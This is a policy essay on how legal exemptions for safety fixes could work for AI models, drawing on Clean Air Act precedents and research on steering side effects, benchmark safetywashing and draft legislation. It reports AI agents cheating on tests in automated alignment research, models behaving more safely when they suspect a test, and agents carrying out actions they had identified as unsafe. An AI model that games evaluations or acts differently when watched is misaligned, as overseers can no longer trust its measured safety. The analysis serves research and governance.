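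The number of side effects varied a lot. On one model, steering towards taking more initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9. Steering that model to be more thorough also made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough.

Similarity between two directions is the same whichever trait the developer steers, so it can't predict a result like that, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues found that low similarity to the refusal direction doesn't reliably show that a new direction will leave refusals intact, although some developers assume it does. Their own method estimates how a change will travel through the model's later layers. It correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.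 A developer could use these predictions to choose what to test, but would still need to run the tests.

Some fixes do little measurable harm. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a set of tests for side effects, found that successfully reducing hallucination, the tendency to make things up, usually had few side effects. However, reducing one form of hallucination caused large swings in bias and political views in two models. Steering refusals affected many other behaviours, and reducing one type of bias could worsen another. Reasoning ability generally held up, unlike in the refusal-training experiments of Huang and colleagues.

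A developer may conclude that a fix is safe if the model still reasons as well as before. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Earlier researchers had recommended preventative steering partly because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on answers that showed sycophancy or hallucination, applied preventative steering at various strengths, and also measured refusals.

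Stronger steering moved MMLU scores by no more than 2.1 points, but it changed how often the models refused requests, sometimes by a large margin. With the strongest steering against hallucination, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 61% to 22% on one model, from 72% to 4% on another and from 91% to 6% on the third. The models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases, so the steering affected refusals much more than hallucination.

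This side effect was welcome, but the steering may mostly have counteracted earlier damage, since fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have badly weakened the models' refusals. That could also explain why the effect looks so much larger than the one in *SteeringSafety*.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and two safety tests disagreed about whether they were good or bad.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench | Unsafe requests answered on XSTest |
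|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rose from 8.2% to 11.9% | Fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fell from 20% to 14% | Rose slightly |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Unchanged at 48% | Rose from 42% to 59% |

A developer who ran only HarmBench on the largest model would have found no side effect, but XSTest showed a substantial one. Tang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smallest differences may be chance, though the 17-point rise is harder to dismiss. A developer who wanted a favourable report could leave that rise out.

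### Comparing methods and checking that they last

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on training material that contained both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. In one case, a model learned to answer in French from examples that also gave reckless advice about extreme sports. The aim was for it to learn the French without the recklessness or any broader misalignment.

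Across nine such tests, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often lost more of the wanted one. Preventative steering did fairly well on both counts, while concept ablation fine-tuning did less well on average. The researchers' own method trains an add-on to display the unwanted trait, attaches it during the main training and then discards it. This method did best, but the results varied too much between tests to rank the methods firmly.

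Riché and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model to display the unwanted trait during training and removes that instruction afterwards. An earlier study reported that the technique cut one form of emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the training of a commercial model. But Riché and colleagues found that the trait could come back when a prompt shared keywords with the old instruction, or even when it told the model to do the opposite. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would conclude that the trait was gone. The simplest form of the add-on method left far fewer of these hidden triggers, though one variant left several.

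Further training can also weaken or remove fixes built into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to make their answers shorter, then trained the models further for ordinary purposes. After one kind of training, all five kept nearly the whole effect. After another, three kept it, one kept 29% and one lost it completely. The further training had reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights, and the model that lost the effect had instead learned another way to produce long answers.

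Shorter answers are a matter of style, but an edit that affected refusals showed a similar pattern. An inspector who looked only at the weights would have found the fix still in place after it had stopped working. Retesting the model's answers would have caught the failure.

### Automated fixes for ten failures

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents worked on ten common faults in small models. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and used the scores to plan the next attempt. Their methods included ordinary fine-tuning and, for some faults, changes to the model's internal directions.

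For each fix, the researchers measured how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before a fix and 85% afterwards, the fix closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%.

| Fault | Share of the gap closed by the best fix |
|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in a goal | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in other text | 79% |
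| Answering disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Revealing private information | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

Each figure combines three to five tests, and a fix had to improve results on every one to score above zero overall. The best fixes also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on larger models.

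The researchers reported only fixes that did not clearly reduce a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Small losses could have gone unnoticed, because they rejected a fix only if the whole 95% margin of error around the fixed model's score lay below the original score. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the original model answers 70% correctly. The margin is about four points either way, so a fix that lowered the true score by three points would pass more often than not. Losses outside the three tested areas, such as in translation, would not have counted.

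A later trial with a larger model used stricter checks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 designed training material for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers rejected every attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested. The best remaining attempt used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

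This trial suggests that a developer can often avoid serious side effects by measuring them and discarding the fixes that cause them. But the developer needs many candidate fixes and a good idea of which side effects to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training, and the work of Glass and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would.

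Rewarding test scores also encourages shortcuts. The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, including ten in which an agent wrote training material that imitated the test. None of the 39 became a reported fix, but the researchers could read the agents' reasoning. An outside official might not be able to see the reasoning of a company's staff.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

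All these measurements assume that a model behaves in tests much as it does in use, and that assumption is becoming harder to check. On December 2, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which concluded that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added that some were weakening faster than they had expected. Monitors often rely on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and testers would look in the same place for signs that the model had identified a possible test.

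That reasoning can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier AISI comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When AISI asked afterwards whether an exchange had been a test, version 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 recognised them 45.5% of the time. But the share of exchanges in which the model mentioned the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only those remarks would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths. The follow-up question isn't conclusive either, because a model may not realise it was in a test until someone asks.

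A model may do poorly in a safety test after a patch because it misunderstood the test, rather than because the patch did any harm. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, while telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

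*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a newer model that suggests the opposite. peralice gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Starting the prompt with a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced version 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but version 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result also conflicts less with the OpenAI results than it seems to, because the added sentence hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test.

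If version 5.2 had been a safety patch for version 5.1, it would have appeared to cut cheating by 23 points without the added sentence and by 46 points with it, so the patch could seem twice as effective depending on how obvious the test was. Measurements of side effects could be distorted in the same way, because more careful behavior during a test can hide new faults as well as old ones.

Testers can't easily correct for this with a single measure of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers eight experiments on 37 models with downloadable weights and finds at least three traits that are only loosely related. A model that is good at recognising tests does not necessarily change its behaviour when it recognises one. Training can also raise safety scores without the model ever mentioning a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, this happened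 when researchers fine-tuned models on documents that described how safety tests work. A developer could accidentally do the same by leaving articles about its own tests in the training material.

Pre-release tests may be reasonably good at measuring how much ability a model loses from a safety patch, but worse at measuring whether the patch made it safer. The same review cites work finding that models react more strongly to signs of a safety test than to signs of an ability test. A measured loss of reasoning, like the one Huang and colleagues found, is therefore probably more trustworthy than a measured gain in honesty.

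Developers can partly compensate by monitoring how a model behaves outside the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI has also begun to track the difference between results in tests and in real use. In April 2025 the company needed only two days of watching real conversations to find the fault in GPT-4o that its tests had missed, but by then the update had reached all of the model's users.

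## How safety exclusions are abused

An owner abuses a safety exclusion by claiming it for a change they know does not deserve it. An owner who honestly expects a change to reduce harm but turns out to be wrong has made an error, even if the harm is just as great. The acid mist at the Gavin plant, for instance, seems to have surprised the company that caused it. Officials need to distinguish abuse from error because penalties harsh enough to deter dishonest owners may also discourage honest ones from attempting repairs.

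Well-documented abuse of the exclusion for pollution control projects is hard to find. That is only weak evidence that owners behaved well, since the 1992 rule did not explicitly require utilities to report their projects and the broader 2002 rule did not last long. There is a much larger record of disputes over routine maintenance, which has its own exclusion from New Source Review. That exclusion depends on how ordinary a repair is, not on whether it makes the plant cleaner. Its history shows how owners respond when changing a plant can trigger review, but not how often they mislabel projects as pollution controls.

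### Presenting an upgrade as a safety change

In the simplest abuse, a plant owner wants an upgrade for commercial reasons but claims the exclusion by presenting the upgrade's safety benefit as the reason for the work. The plant is then cheaper to run, so it runs more and its total emissions rise.

Nearly every modernisation lowers emissions per unit of output, so a benefit is easy to find. Seitz cited a 1989 court decision about a cement company in Puerto Rico whose modernised plant would pollute less for each ton it made. The plant still needed review because its greater efficiency might lead the company to use it more. The decision illustrates the problem but is not a case of abuse, because it came before EPA wrote its exclusion for control projects into the New Source Review rules.

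Even a genuine control device can lead to more production. Seitz told officials to watch for "loadshifting", in which a company moves work to the unit with the new controls. This may reduce total pollution if the work moves from a dirtier unit. But if the chemical plant in his guidance ran its oxidiser 50% more than forecast, nitrogen oxide emissions would be 300 tons instead of 200. An official who saw only the higher figure could not tell whether the owner had planned the extra production or had found more customers.

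The exclusion for drug labels leaves less room for this abuse, because it covers stronger warnings but not weaker ones.

### Combining a safety change with something else

Bundling requires a real safety change. The owner attaches an upgrade to it, and the safety benefit conceals or outweighs the upgrade's harm. The EU's rule on combined software updates prevents this by treating a risky feature the same way whether or not it comes with a security fix.

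A method that EPA adopted in 2020 for calculating emissions under New Source Review raises a similar concern. It lets an owner subtract a project's emission decreases from its increases before comparing the result with the threshold for review. Suppose the threshold is 40 tons a year, and a factory adds a production line that emits 500 tons a year while promising to cut 470 tons by running an old boiler less. The calculated increase is 30 tons, so the project falls below the threshold.

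forecast change: 500 − 470 = 30 tons, so no review

change if the boiler runs as before: 500 tons

*Project Emissions Accounting* (2026), from the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), argues that the policy gives industry a "near limitless ability" to increase pollution without review. That goes too far for a project whose promised cuts happen, but the criticism is fair if nobody can enforce the promise. EPA (2024) proposed making these cuts enforceable. Deliberate abuse remains a predicted risk without a documented case of a company promising cuts it never meant to make.

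An owner could also try to use the same reduction twice. The oxidiser in Seitz's guidance removes 3,000 tons of organic vapours, which justifies the 200 tons of nitrogen oxides it emits. If the owner then used 2,900 tons of that reduction as a credit to offset vapours from a new production line, the net result would be 200 more tons of nitrogen oxides and only 100 fewer tons of vapours. Seitz allowed some credits but told officials to refuse any that would undo the benefit that had qualified the project for the exclusion, whereas the 2002 rule allowed none.

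### Splitting a large change into small ones

When a trigger depends on size, an owner can divide a renovation into projects that each fall below the limit. EPA's October 2003 equipment replacement rule would have made this easier. It concerned routine maintenance, which EPA had judged case by case, weighing the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work.

The new rule let owners replace parts with identical or equivalent ones without review, even if emissions rose. The parts could cost up to 20% of the price of replacing the whole process unit, such as a boiler and its connected equipment. The work also could not change the unit's basic design or cause it to exceed its existing emission limits.

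Suppose a unit would cost $500 million to replace, which makes the limit $100 million. An owner who spent $95 million on new parts every two years would spend $475 million in five rounds, 95% of the cost of a new unit. None of the rounds would lead to review unless officials treated all five as one project.

New York and other states challenged the rule in court. The State of New York's *Final Opening Brief of Government Petitioners* (2006) argued that the 20% limit was unreasonable for power companies, and that owners could exempt themselves without recording the decision. The court had suspended the rule in December 2003, before it took effect, so nobody knows how many owners would have split their projects.

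In March 2006, the D.C. Circuit unanimously struck the rule down in *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency*, without deciding whether 20% was a sensible figure. Judge Rogers relied on the Clean Air Act's wording, which covers "any physical change" that increases emissions. EPA had argued that "physical change" was ambiguous and that the agency could define it. Rogers answered that the word "any" brought in every ordinary meaning of the phrase, including replacing equipment, and that an agency could ignore such a broad word only in "a Humpty Dumpty world".

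The ruling still allowed EPA to ignore trivial increases in emissions, and the judges expressed no opinion on how it had used that power. EPA therefore still had to decide when several small jobs count as one large one. Its 2024 proposal would also have changed the definition of "project".

### Choosing a favourable baseline

An owner can make an increase look like a decrease by comparing the changed system with an unusually bad period in its past. Suppose a plant emitted 1,000 tons a year nine years ago, emits 600 tons now and will emit 950 tons after a renovation. The owner can claim a decrease of 50 tons a year by using the figure from nine years ago, even though emissions will rise by 350 tons from their current level.

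compared with now: 950 − 600 = an increase of 350 tons

compared with nine years ago: 950 − 1,000 = a decrease of 50 tons

An owner who picks the dirtiest two years in the ten-year window, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2005, is using the rule as written. The rule is arguably too generous, but the owner acts in bad faith only if they misreport the figures.

The equipment replacement rule would have been even looser, because it compared a unit's emissions with its legal limit. A unit with a limit of 5,000 tons that emitted 3,000 could have added almost 2,000 tons without review.

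An AI developer can similarly choose which earlier version of a model to use as the baseline. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, one model looked safer after a safety patch than the version just before it, but less safe than its parent. This laboratory result does not show that any company has chosen a baseline to mislead people.

### Keeping an old system in service

An exclusion can prolong an exemption even when no one makes a false claim. The owner can keep making justified repairs, so the old system never needs replacing.

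The best-known case concerns routine maintenance. In 1987 the Wisconsin Electric Power Company decided to overhaul five units at its 50-year-old Port Washington plant. It had previously planned to scrap the plant and build a new one. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform*, which criticises the programme, the company thought that replacing old equipment counted as routine maintenance. EPA found that the work was not routine because it would extend the plant's life. In 1990 a federal appeals court rejected the company's argument that such a project was not a change.

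It is hard to accuse the company of bad faith, because it had asked EPA whether the overhaul would need review, which gave officials the chance to refuse the generous reading it wanted. A company could stretch a safety exclusion in the same way, but examples are lacking, so for now this too is a predicted risk.

### Deciding for oneself and keeping no records

Some rules let owners decide whether their own changes are exempt. If an owner wrongly exempts a change and keeps no record of the reasons or the later emissions, officials may not learn of the change for years.

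The government can take years to challenge a change to a power plant. In March 2007 the US government filed a complaint against Kentucky Utilities over changes the company had made in 1997 to the largest coal unit at its E. W. Brown plant. The case did not involve a claimed pollution control project. The government alleged that the changes let the unit burn more coal and emit more sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates, without the controls that the law required. Officials discovered the alleged violations by asking the company for information, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *Coal fired utility fined for clean air violations*.

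The company settled the case and agreed to spend about $135 million on pollution controls. EPA expected the settlement to cut the unit's sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions by more than 31,000 tons a year from 2007 levels. The 1997 changes may not have caused all of that pollution, since the new controls would also remove emissions that the unit was producing before the changes. The settlement also does not establish that the company knew it needed a permit. A written forecast from 1997 could have helped show whether it knew, and might have cleared the company of bad faith. This is another reason to support the court's 2005 objection to EPA's record-keeping exemption.

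### The 2024 *Safetywashing* study

Few laws yet give AI developers a safety exclusion to abuse, but researchers have studied how easily an ordinary model improvement can pass for a safety improvement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, mostly reflected how capable a model was.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put each test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination gave each model a single capability score and accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed:

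capability correlation = rank correlation (capability scores, safety scores)

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed. For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two similar entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a good score indicates | Correlation with capability |
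|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Showing fewer stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
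| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked model capability, so a developer could have raised them just by training a larger model. More capable models scored worse on the benchmarks for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

How a score is calculated could matter as much as the property it is meant to measure. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

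The study also describes a real case of mislabelling. The BBQ benchmark tests models for social bias, but some of its questions contain enough information to have a clear answer. BBQ's creators presented these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, and results on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those results as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues called this a mistake. That seems the fairest reading, because anyone might assume that every question in a bias test measures bias. They also wrote that people can present capability gains as safety advances "intentionally or not", and listed public relations and competition for research grants among the motives.

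A safety benefit can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more still misleads fewer people. The study is better evidence against crediting safety research with such a gain. It also compared different models, so a regulator cannot use it to determine why a particular update improved a score.

### What later studies found

Later work has mostly supported the distinction between recognising harm and avoiding it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, correlated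 at only 0.08 with a combined knowledge score, although this rose to 0.34 in a larger group of 41 models.

R-Judge's headline score had a further weakness. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records were unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score:

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

The program outscores five of the 21 models with usable results, even though it cannot distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making it more likely to treat any record as unsafe.

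Refusal tests can reward models for refusing harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and found that the benchmarks measured three traits: strictness in refusing, truthfulness and the handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did better on two of the main refusal tests tended to answer fewer harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A company that reported only the refusal tests could call a model safer when the model had mostly become less helpful.

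Studies disagree on whether more capable models behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relationship (a correlation of about 0.10). In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, the newer of two Claude models scored 0.71 points higher on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that the most capable models often had lower safety scores, but those scores partly penalised knowledge of dangerous biology, which capable models usually have. *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that more capable agents were generally safer on long tasks, probably in part because they reasoned better.

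Small samples probably explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues initially found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

### One release with two benefits

Suppose a developer trains a model to work step by step through the consequences of an agent's actions. The training material includes ordinary planning problems and examples of unsafe behaviour. For comparison, the developer also trains a copy of the old model on the planning problems alone.

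| Test | Old model | New release | Copy trained without the safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions recognised | 70% | 85% | 82% |
| General reasoning problems solved | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Harmful requests answered after a jailbreak | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Questions on dangerous chemistry answered correctly | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The new release scores 15 points higher at recognising the unsafe actions. The copy gained 12 points without any safety examples, so most of the improvement came from better reasoning. The release is no better at resisting jailbreaks, and it has more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Recognising an unsafe action also does not guarantee that a model will avoid it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that in several benchmarks, agents have identified an action as unsafe and then carried it out.

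But a release can improve both safety and general reasoning without the developer having deceived anyone. If the developer uses the model to monitor other agents, and those agents attempt 1,000 unsafe actions a month, the new version will catch about 850 where the old one caught 700. The extra catches prevent harm whether they come from the safety examples or from better reasoning. If officials held back the release for six months because its general reasoning had also improved, the old monitor would miss about 900 unsafe actions that the new one would have caught. The model's greater ability in dangerous chemistry is a good reason to examine the release, but it is a side effect and does not show that the developer lied.

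Whether the developer acted in good faith depends on what it knew and what it told people. If it published the whole table, nobody could reasonably accuse it of safetywashing. If it had the table but announced only that "safety training" had raised detection from 70% to 85%, the announcement would be misleading even though both numbers were true. A developer that never trained the comparison copy might make the same announcement in good faith.

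Industry groups made a similar complaint about suspicion after the 2006 ruling. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects EPA's Loosening of Air Rule* quotes John Engler, president of the National Association of Manufacturers, as saying that the Clean Air Act could "trigger an endless review process" for owners who merely wanted to repair or upgrade their plants. His concern about repairs was reasonable, but the rule he was defending would also have exempted large replacements that increased pollution. Officials can take both concerns seriously by punishing concealment more severely than mistaken forecasts. An owner who expects them to treat every wrong forecast as a lie will put as little as possible in writing, or leave the fault unrepaired.

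## Ways to write a safety exclusion for AI models

A legislature that licenses new AI models and exempts older ones can exclude every safety fix from the changes that trigger a review, exclude none, or exclude only those that meet certain conditions. There is a good case for each option. The choice matters less if reviews are short or the exemption will end soon.

### The case for excluding every safety fix

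Suppose a model gives 400 harmful answers a day because of a fault that its developer knows how to fix. During a 90-day review of the fix, the model would give another 36,000. If the developer left the fault alone because fixing it might end the exemption, the harmful answers would continue for as long as people used the model.

A mistaken fix also does less lasting damage to a model than to a power plant, because a developer can restore the old weights within a day or so, while reinstalling an old boiler takes much longer. That makes it more reasonable to let developers make a fix first and have officials check it afterwards.

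In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) warns against defining substantial modification so broadly that companies stop improving their systems for fear of new obligations. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that includes his paper, and they would benefit from a narrower definition. But his warning rests on the same reasoning as the plant owner example in the first section, and it would apply to a small developer as much as to Apple.

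### The case for excluding none

The exemption exists because changing a finished model is expensive. A developer that is about to retrain the model anyway has already accepted part of that expense, like Shavell's factory owner who has shut down for renovation. Discovering a serious fault is also a good reason to examine a model more closely if no official has ever reviewed it. And if every change of a certain size ends the exemption, nobody has to argue about which changes were made for safety.

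The obvious objection is that developers will leave known faults in place. Supporters of this option can answer with a separate duty to repair them. In the first section's example, the plant owner would lose $3 million by making the repair and risking review, and nothing by leaving the fault alone. A penalty changes that choice if the owner expects it to cost more than $3 million. If officials detect a quarter of unrepaired faults, the fine has to exceed $12 million:

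25% × $12 million = $3 million

A duty to repair known faults is difficult to apply to AI models because the developer is often the only one who knows about a fault. The duty also gives developers a reason not to look for faults, since a company that never tests for deception won't know of any to correct. The legislature would therefore need to require testing as well, which would mean applying much of the new law to exempt models. Shavell's argument already supports doing so for recurring duties such as testing and reporting.

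### The case for conditions

Safety fixes vary too much for the law to exclude all of them or none. A filter that the developer can switch off leaves the model unchanged, while refusal training has cut one model's score on reasoning tests by about half. Conditions on the exclusion let lawmakers require what the public needs from each fix, such as evidence that the risk fell, a search for side effects and a way to undo the change.

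Conditions make an exclusion more complex. Lawyers can argue over each one, and a small developer may find five conditions as discouraging as a review. Conditions also rely on proxies, such as a stated purpose or a test score, which can stop tracking what legislators care about. Researchers at LawAI, a legal institute, call this the "governance misspecification problem". For example, some refusal tests reward models for refusing harmless requests.

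### Short reviews and fixed end dates

Developers avoid review because it is expensive, so a legislature could make review cheaper instead of writing an exclusion. In the first section's example, a 2% chance of a $30 million review added an expected $600,000 to the cost of each patch. A $100,000 review would deter fewer patches, even if every patch required one.

Schnurr explains that the Commission's guide to EU product rules already does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification leaves unaffected. A similar rule for AI models would leave little to retest after a developer adds an output filter. It would help less with retraining, because nobody can be sure in advance which tests are safe to skip.

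A short review also needs enough reviewers. If 20 exempt models each received 50 patches a year, officials would have 1,000 patches to examine. At ten days of staff time each, the agency would need about 45 people with skills that AI companies pay very well for. In the United States, the agency would also have to write its rules first, so the first ten-day review could come years after Congress ordered it. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, predicts that the limits on agency rulemaking will be the largest obstacle to a system of approvals.

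A fixed end date is easier to run. If an exemption will end in *n* years whatever happens, a developer that loses it now only pays for compliance sooner. With a compliance cost of C and an interest rate of r, the loss is:

C − C ÷ (1 + r)^n

Take the same $30 million, an interest rate of 8% and a 20% chance that the repair ends the exemption:

one year left: 20% × (30 − 30 ÷ 1.08) ≈ $0.4 million

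ten years left: 20% × (30 − 30 ÷ 1.08^10) ≈ $3.2 million

The repair in the first section was worth a net $3 million before the cost of review, so the owner would make it with one year left on the exemption but not with ten. If the law has no trigger and relies only on the date, as the EU does for older general-purpose models, the repair doesn't affect the exemption.

A fixed end date for the exemption suits AI better than electricity, because developers replace models much sooner than utilities replace power plants. But until that date, a developer can also upgrade the model freely. At the pace of AI progress in 2026, two years of unlimited upgrades could turn a modest exempt model into one of the most capable in the world. A legislature could cap upgrades in the meantime, but officials would again have to decide which changes count.

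Regulating the company instead of the model would also make exemptions matter less. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests applying frontier rules to developers that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. These developers' duties to test models and report incidents could cover both old and new models, so only the rules about how to build a model would still need an exemption.

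### What current proposals would do with a fix

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes policies to address the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for British politicians, describes a licensing system in which developers would need a training licence to train a model using more than 10^25 operations. They would also need an application licence to build on a licensed model or modify an approved one. Modifications that don't significantly upgrade a model's capabilities would be approved automatically.

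That is close to a safety exclusion, but it depends on what the model can do rather than how safely it behaves. A fix that made a model leak more private data could get automatic approval, while refusal training that also improved its coding might not. The brief does not mention safety fixes, or models that developers trained before the system began.

ControlAI would also forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. Read literally, this would outlaw fixes designed by AI agents, including the ones that Chen and colleagues found so effective. In a version of the brief for other countries, ControlAI adds that the regulator could delete the systems of developers that break such prohibitions and revoke their licences.

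The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would leave less room for exempt models. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would pause advanced development until a new department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons.

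Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that a model needs only one of the listed traits to fall under the ban, and that the ban covers possession. It also notes that the sponsors described today's models as able to automate AI research, which is one of those traits. If that reading is right, leaving such a model unchanged would not make it exempt.

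Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes that the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which resembles an airworthiness directive. The summary does not mention routine safety updates. A fix that cut a model's deception by two-thirds would help its users, but under a literal reading of the bill the model would still be banned because it could still deceive people. Developers might also hesitate to experiment on such a model, even to repair it, because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, according to *Reason*, apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

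Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, including the many trained above the new limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

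Under thresholds like these, the treatment of a fix depends on whether officials count its computation alone or add it to the model's original training. Refusal training that takes 10^21 operations is well below both limits on its own, but adding it to DeepSeek-R1's original training brings the total to four times the level of the ban. Inspectors would also check that monitored runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a list. This would make secret research easier to detect, but it could also delay the use of a new way of removing deception until officials add it to the list.

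### Five draft rules

The five rules below are illustrations and do not come from any bill or treaty. They assume a law that lists certain risks, such as help with weapons, hacking, deception and leaks of private data, and sets a standard test for each. A change to an exempt model would leave the exemption intact under:

- a purpose rule, if the developer's main purpose is to reduce a listed risk;
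- a no-increase rule, if the change reduces at least one listed risk and increases none;
- an order rule, if the regulator has ordered the change to correct a named fault;
- a plan rule, if the change falls within a plan that the regulator approved in advance and passes the plan's tests;
- a release-first rule, if the developer notifies the regulator within 24 hours of release, submits independent test results within 14 days and keeps the old version ready to restore.

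Under the release-first rule, the regulator could order the developer to restore the old version if the tests did not show a clear overall reduction in risk, or if the score for any listed risk worsened by more than one percentage point. A developer that had acted in good faith would keep its exemption after doing so.

| Rule | Who decides | Evidence | Wait before release | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
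| Purpose | Developer, subject to later challenge | Plans, training material, internal messages | None | Regulator must prove a different main purpose |
| No increase | Independent tester | The same tests on the old and new versions | About three weeks | Developer must prove that no listed risk rose |
| Order | Regulator | Incident reports and the developer's tests | Two days in an emergency, otherwise about two months | Regulator must prove the fault |
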